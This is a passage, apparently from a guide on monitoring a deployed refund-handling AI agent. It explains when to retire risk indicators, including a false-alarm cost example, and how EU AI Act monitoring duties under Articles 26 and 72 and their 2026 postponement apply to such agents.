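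An indicator should be removed once the cause of the risk it tracks is gone. If the agent starts fetching each seller's terms live before every refund, it no longer has a copy that can fall out of date, and that row of the dashboard should track failed fetches instead. An indicator that always moves with another, or whose alarms never lead to action, is also a candidate for removal.

A lack of alarms isn't enough reason to retire an indicator, because the indicator may be broken or the risk may be rare. A test case can rule out a broken indicator. Frequent false alarms aren't enough reason either. Suppose an indicator raised 20 alarms in a year and 19 were false. At two hours each and $20 an hour, they cost $800. If the one real alarm saved $2,500, the indicator paid for itself, though a tighter alarm level might have saved some of the 38 hours spent on false alarms. The shop should run any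 replacement beside the old indicator for a few weeks and record why it made the change.

### Monitoring duties in the EU AI Act

The EU will legally require parts of this work for some agents. Its AI Act places monitoring duties on both the organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems, called deployers, and the providers that develop these systems or put them into service under their own name.

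The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers. They must monitor the system according to its instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A dashboard row with an owner, a red level and a tested off switch would help deployers meet several of these duties.

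Article 72, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks, and to check that it still complies with the Act. They also need a written monitoring plan. A shop that built its own high-risk agent could have both sets of duties.

None of this binds deployers yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 26 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. The amendment doesn't explicitly postpone Article 72. However, that article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk start on those same dates, so its duties should in practice begin then too. The Commission has until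 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

The refund agent is probably outside these rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives recruitment, creditworthiness and life and health insurance as examples of the areas in Annex III, and refunds don't resemble any of them. But if the shop let an agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, that could count as assessing creditworthiness. A system already in use before the relevant date would generally come under the rules only if its design changed significantly afterwards. The duty to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026.

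The six-month minimum for logs would also be too short for some of the checks described here. A shop that deletes its traces after six months can't compare this December with the last one or replay an incident from last spring. It could keep the short record of each request for longer, without the customer's messages, as far as data protection law allows.
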